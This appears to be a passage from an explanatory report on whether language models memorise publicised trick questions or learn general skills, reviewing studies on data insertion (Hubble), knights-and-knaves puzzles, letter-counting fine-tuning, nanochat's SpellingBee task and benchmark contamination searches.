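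The most relevant result for trick questions comes from WinoGrande, a test in which every question has a twin with the opposite answer. The older test on which it is modelled has a well-known pair about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. The reader has to work out that "it" means the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second. WinoGrande replaces "it" with a blank and offers both nouns as answers.

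Wei and colleagues inserted only one question from each pair. In one version of the experiment they filled in the blank, so the trophy sentence, if inserted, would have stated that the trophy doesn't fit because the trophy is too large. They then tested the models on the twins, and the models did worse on these than on questions they had never seen in either form.

This probably happened because the model had learned which noun follows that opening, while the word that reverses the answer comes only at the end. Learning one version therefore left it worse off than learning neither. If publicity taught a model to say "drive" in this way, it should become more likely to recommend driving to the car wash for a gift card.

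The damage didn't show up in every measure. When Wei and colleagues gave the models five worked examples first, the smaller model trained on 500 billion tokens scored 63% on WinoGrande with or without the insertions, and the one trained on 100 billion scored 59% either way. Nobody could have told from these scores alone that either model had memorised anything.

The stored answers also depended on how the question was presented. When the researchers inserted a WinoGrande question into the training data as a multiple-choice item but tested it as a fill-in sentence, more copies could lower accuracy. Models trained on paraphrases of questions from MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, also failed to answer the original questions.

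### When exposure does carry over

One of the larger models was trained on paraphrases of the invented biographies instead of exact copies, and it could often supply other details about a person when given only the name. With many repetitions, it did this better than the model trained on exact copies. Varied wording apparently helped it store the facts in a more usable form.

This matters because web discussion of a trick question is also varied, and often explains the answer. Hubble's insertions included the right answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much a model learns from explanations.

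In another of Hubble's tests, ELLie, training on very similar questions did seem to help. ELLie asks about sentences that leave out words the reader has to supply. Standard models scored close to zero, while models trained on some of the test questions got more than half of the others right. Many ELLie questions share a first sentence and differ only in what they ask about it, so these models had often trained on a close variant of the question they were tested on. They may also have learned what form of answer the test expects, which would matter a lot for a model that starts near zero.

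### How many copies, and when

The same number of copies had less effect on the models trained on 500 billion tokens than on those trained on 100 billion. If only the share of the training data mattered, one copy among 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as 150 copies among the 15 trillion used for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model. Large models would probably need fewer than 150, because Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models memorised items from fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter ones.

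A viral question could easily draw more than 150 comments, as the car wash post did on Hacker News alone. But most comments don't repeat the question and its answer, so they are weaker training material than the copies in Hubble.

Timing also made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues inserted the items only during the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer remembered them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, it remembered more than when they spread the same items over the whole run. Post-training comes later still, so a developer who adds a question then may need few copies for the model to remember it, but Hubble's models had no post-training, so they can't be used to check this.

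### Knights, knaves and a score for memorisation

An experiment with logic puzzles shows that a model can memorise and learn to reason at the same time.

In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Anna says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. Whether or not Anna is lying, exactly one of them must be a knave. Ben's claim is therefore false, so he is the knave and Anna is the knight. If Ben says instead that at least one of them is a knave, his claim is true and both answers are reversed.

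Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote a program that generates such puzzles, solves them and makes changes of this kind. They used it to calculate a memorisation score:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − CR)

The consistency ratio (CR) is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 50 of those 90 after the change, CR is 50/90 and LiMem is 0.40, the proportion of all the puzzles that it solves only in their original form.

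A model that reasons unreliably would also get a positive score. If it has the same probability p of solving any puzzle, changed or not, its expected LiMem is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Only a score well above this, or one much higher for training puzzles than for new ones, is good evidence of memorisation.

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two models, or trained them further on a small set of examples. For puzzles with three to eight people, each training set contained 1,000 puzzles of one size. They trained Llama 3 8B on its set 50 times and GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, five times. GPT-4o-mini learned to solve nearly all its training puzzles of some sizes. But the models' memorisation scores reached about 0.5 on eight-person training puzzles, twice what unreliable reasoning could produce.

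Rewording the puzzles lowered accuracy less than changing their logic did. When a separate test swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero. The models applied the usual convention they had learned instead of the definition in the question. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may also have learned to associate knights with honesty from other text.

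Even so, the models improved on puzzles that were not in the training data. Training on puzzles of one size generally raised accuracy on other sizes. When Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, it solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none, while guessing would solve one in 256. It also solved about 90% of new puzzles with four or five people. Stored answers could not have produced these results, so the model must have learned a general procedure from the answers alone.

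As training went on, Llama 3 memorised more puzzles, but of the training puzzles it could solve, it got a smaller share wrong when they were changed. Clear signs of memorisation in this model therefore wouldn't show that it had learned nothing else.

Xie and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on answers that were all wrong, and it still improved on new puzzles. They had changed the roles of only some of the people in each answer, and they suggest that the model learned from the parts that were still right. This is doubtful because the method changed more than half of the roles on average. The model may have learned something simpler, such as how to set out an answer. GPT-4o-mini, trained on five-person puzzles, improved when at most half of the answers were wrong but not when all of them were.

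### One question repeated or thousands of different ones

Hubble and the logic-puzzle study tested very different kinds of exposure, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether exposure leads to general learning. In Hubble, the models saw a limited number of questions from each test, scattered through billions of tokens of unrelated text. Wei and colleagues suspect this was too little practice for the models to learn the task. Xie and colleagues trained their models repeatedly on at least 1,000 different puzzles of one kind, with nothing else in between. The puzzles also all followed the same rules, whereas WinoGrande questions draw on unrelated facts about everyday life.

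A famous trick question copied across the web is more like Hubble's insertions. Generating thousands of questions of the same type, as a developer might, is closer to what Xie and colleagues did. On this evidence, publicity alone should mostly lead a model to store the answer, while deliberately training it on many similar questions can also teach it the skill.

Researchers have since used Knights and Knaves puzzles to train models. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) describes training small Qwen models on puzzles with three to seven people and rewarding correct and properly formatted answers. A later model may therefore solve new Knights and Knaves puzzles because it was trained on similar ones.

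### Memorisation that the usual test misses

A model can also keep memorising after it has stopped improving. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems with written solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the model scored 75.6% after three passes through the training data and 76.4% after ten.

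Its accuracy hid a change that was visible in its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Perplexity is calculated as

exp(−average log probability per token)

so it is 1 if the model is certain of every token and rises as the text becomes less probable. Ruan and colleagues calculated it for the reference solutions to the test problems and found it several times higher after ten passes. They think the model had become attached to the solution paths in its training data. It could usually still reach the right answer, but it treated other valid ways of getting there as very unlikely.

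This lowered average accuracy on six other sets of maths and science questions from 60.2% to 58.1%, although accuracy rose on one of them. The researchers also added a harmless opening to the prompts, such as a remark about working through the problem together. With these openings, the model averaged 74.1% after three passes and 72.4% after ten.

These differences are small and come from two points in a single training run, so they could partly be due to chance. But they show why a developer might not notice heavy memorisation. If a company trained a model heavily on walk-or-drive questions and tested it on more questions of the same type, the score could stay high while the model became less able to handle unfamiliar wording.

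### Teaching GPT-4o to count one letter

Letter counting is a good test of whether training on a skill carries over, because researchers can train a model on one letter and test it on another. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), Conde, Martínez and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to count the r's in several thousand English words. They trained separate versions for a and m in the same way, then tested each version on all three letters in 7,790 words.

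| | Errors counting r | Errors counting a | Errors counting m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained to count r | 0.74% | 12.62% | 1.60% |
| Trained to count a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained to count m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Training on r nearly eliminated errors for m but made almost no difference for a. Training on a helped with both r and m, though less. The model had learned something between a list of r-counts and a general ability to count letters, but the table doesn't show what. The version trained on r had not been trained on m, so it must have used spelling knowledge that GPT-4o already had. This fits the finding that models often have spelling knowledge that they don't use when they answer immediately.

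Conde and colleagues say that they tested the models on different words from those used in training, but the original GPT-4o made exactly 1,188 errors on both sets. Error counts on two different random sets would match exactly only about 1% of the time, so they may have accidentally tested the model on its training words. If so, memorisation could explain the headline result of 0.74%, but not the improvement on m, because the training examples contained no counts of m's.

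### How nanochat teaches spelling and counting

Commercial developers don't publish the examples they use to correct trick questions, but Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published his in October 2025. They are part of nanochat, his code for building a small ChatGPT-style model from scratch. Willison (2025) reported in *nanochat* that training the model costs as little as $100. The code includes a task called SpellingBee, and Karpathy's comment at the top gives counting the r's in "strawberry" as an example of the task's purpose.

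*Task Implementations*, a guide that reproduces parts of the code, shows how the program makes the examples. The program puts a word and a letter into one of many question templates, such as "How many times does {letter} appear in {word}". Some templates are in Spanish, Chinese, Korean, French, German or Japanese. This variety should make it harder for the model to tie the method to one phrasing.

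The program then writes a model answer. The answer first spells the word with commas between the letters, which breaks up the tokens. Next it goes through the letters one by one, numbering each and adding to a running total whenever it finds the letter being counted. For "strawberry", the total becomes one at the third letter, two at the eighth and three at the ninth. The answer then repeats the count with a line of Python and gives the final number.

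Karpathy separated spelling from counting because learning the spelling of each token is the harder part. A second task, SimpleSpelling, only has the model spell out words, which gives it much more spelling practice for the same amount of text. A copy of nanochat's fine-tuning script, *chat_sft.py*, loads both tasks along with general conversations and school maths.

In *nanochat d24* (2026), someone else's version of the model scored 0.0% on SpellingBee before fine-tuning, 79.7% afterwards and 87.1% after a further stage of training with rewards. The rise from zero exaggerates how much it learned, because a model that hasn't yet learned to hold a conversation may fail by not answering in the expected form. Before fine-tuning, this one also scored 0.0% on school maths.

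The final scores are also hard to interpret. SpellingBee marks only the final number, and the example answers in its training data teach the model to run Python before giving that number. A model that miscounted by hand could still be right by copying the program's result. Testing the model with Python switched off would show whether it had learned to count.

The test questions come from the same generator as the practice questions, so the score also doesn't measure performance on other letter tasks, such as finding the longest word in a sentence. Xu and Ma's training on letter counting made Llama 3 worse at other questions about the letters in a word. Karpathy's separate spelling practice might avoid that, because many such questions depend on spelling, but SpellingBee doesn't test this.

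Nanochat shows that a developer can target the "strawberry" question without having the model memorise its answer, by training it on other words and a written method. This is not evidence that any company fixed its models this way. The Claude models that spelled out "blueberry" could have learned to do so from ordinary reasoning training.

### What a search of the training data can prove

When the training data is public, researchers can search it for a question instead of inferring from a model's answers whether the model has seen it. Before training Hubble, Wei and colleagues searched their web text for the material they planned to insert and removed 7,540 documents that matched. These made up less than 0.002% of the collection, but leaving them in would have made the researchers' counts of how often each text appeared wrong.

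Such a search can still miss related questions, as happened with ELLie, where they passed the check for duplicates. A search for a viral question's exact wording would also miss indirect discussion of it. Outsiders can't do this search for a closed commercial model, so they have to look on the web instead.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* reports a web search for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. A question counted as found if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. By this standard, 13.8% of the questions were online. The paper also estimates that contamination raised accuracy by four points. This gain was calculated, not measured, by multiplying the models' reported accuracy by the share of questions found and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

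The paper tested rewording on six models, using 100 other MMLU questions. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that described the main subject indirectly instead of naming it. The models differed a lot. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 68.8% on the indirect versions, while GPT-4o, which had written the paraphrases, rose from 58.8% to 67.7% on them.

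A drop like Qwen's is consistent with memorisation, but it could also occur because an indirect description requires the model to identify the subject before it can answer. Some of the results also look unreliable. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29.2% of the original four-option questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with how the test extracted its answers. The paper also reports an average drop of 11.5 points in its breakdown by subject but 7.0 in its breakdown by model.

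Because the search and the rewording used different questions, they can't show whether rewording lowers accuracy more on questions that are online. The paper notes that both methods flag similar subjects, such as law and ethics. But those subjects might be more sensitive to rewording for other reasons, since the exact wording of a legal question often matters. A better test would reword both the questions found online and those not found, then compare the drops in accuracy.

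In a third experiment, the models had to restore a hidden word of the question or a hidden wrong answer option. This test flagged 72.5% of the questions as memorised, which is probably much too high, because a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. The completion test that Fascendini and colleagues used on riddles is harder to pass by guessing.

Finding the answer on a web page would not prove that the model memorised it. The developer may have filtered out the page or collected the training data before the page appeared. Hubble shows that even if the page was in the data, the model may have seen it too rarely or too early in training to remember it. The model may also know the answer from textbooks and not have needed the page. Even a perfect web search that found nothing would not rule out memorisation, because the model may have seen the question in private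 training data.

### From small open models to frontier ones

The largest Hubble model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on a thirtieth as much text as Llama 3. Frontier models are larger, which lets them memorise text from fewer copies, but their training sets are also larger, which dilutes each copy. The number of copies that Hubble's models needed is therefore a poor guide to how often a viral post must appear before GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 memorises it.

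Written reasoning is a bigger difference. Wei and colleagues mostly had their models choose between given answers by comparing probabilities, without a written step in which they could detect that "large" had become "small". A model that reasons first can check a remembered answer against the question, although some models reason their way back to the familiar version. The WinoGrande result is most likely to apply to models that answer immediately.

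Stronger models may also have less need to memorise, because storing an answer adds little when a model can already work it out. GPT-4o-mini generally had lower memorisation scores than Llama 3 8B, and OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of eight-person puzzles without Xie and colleagues' training. A strong model may still memorise an answer if the question appears often enough.

A developer could test this directly by running post-training twice from the same starting model, once with the publicised question and once without, then giving both versions the original question, its twin and new questions of the same kind. This would take far less compute than repeating pretraining, but it would measure only what the question adds during post-training, beyond what the model had already learned from the web.
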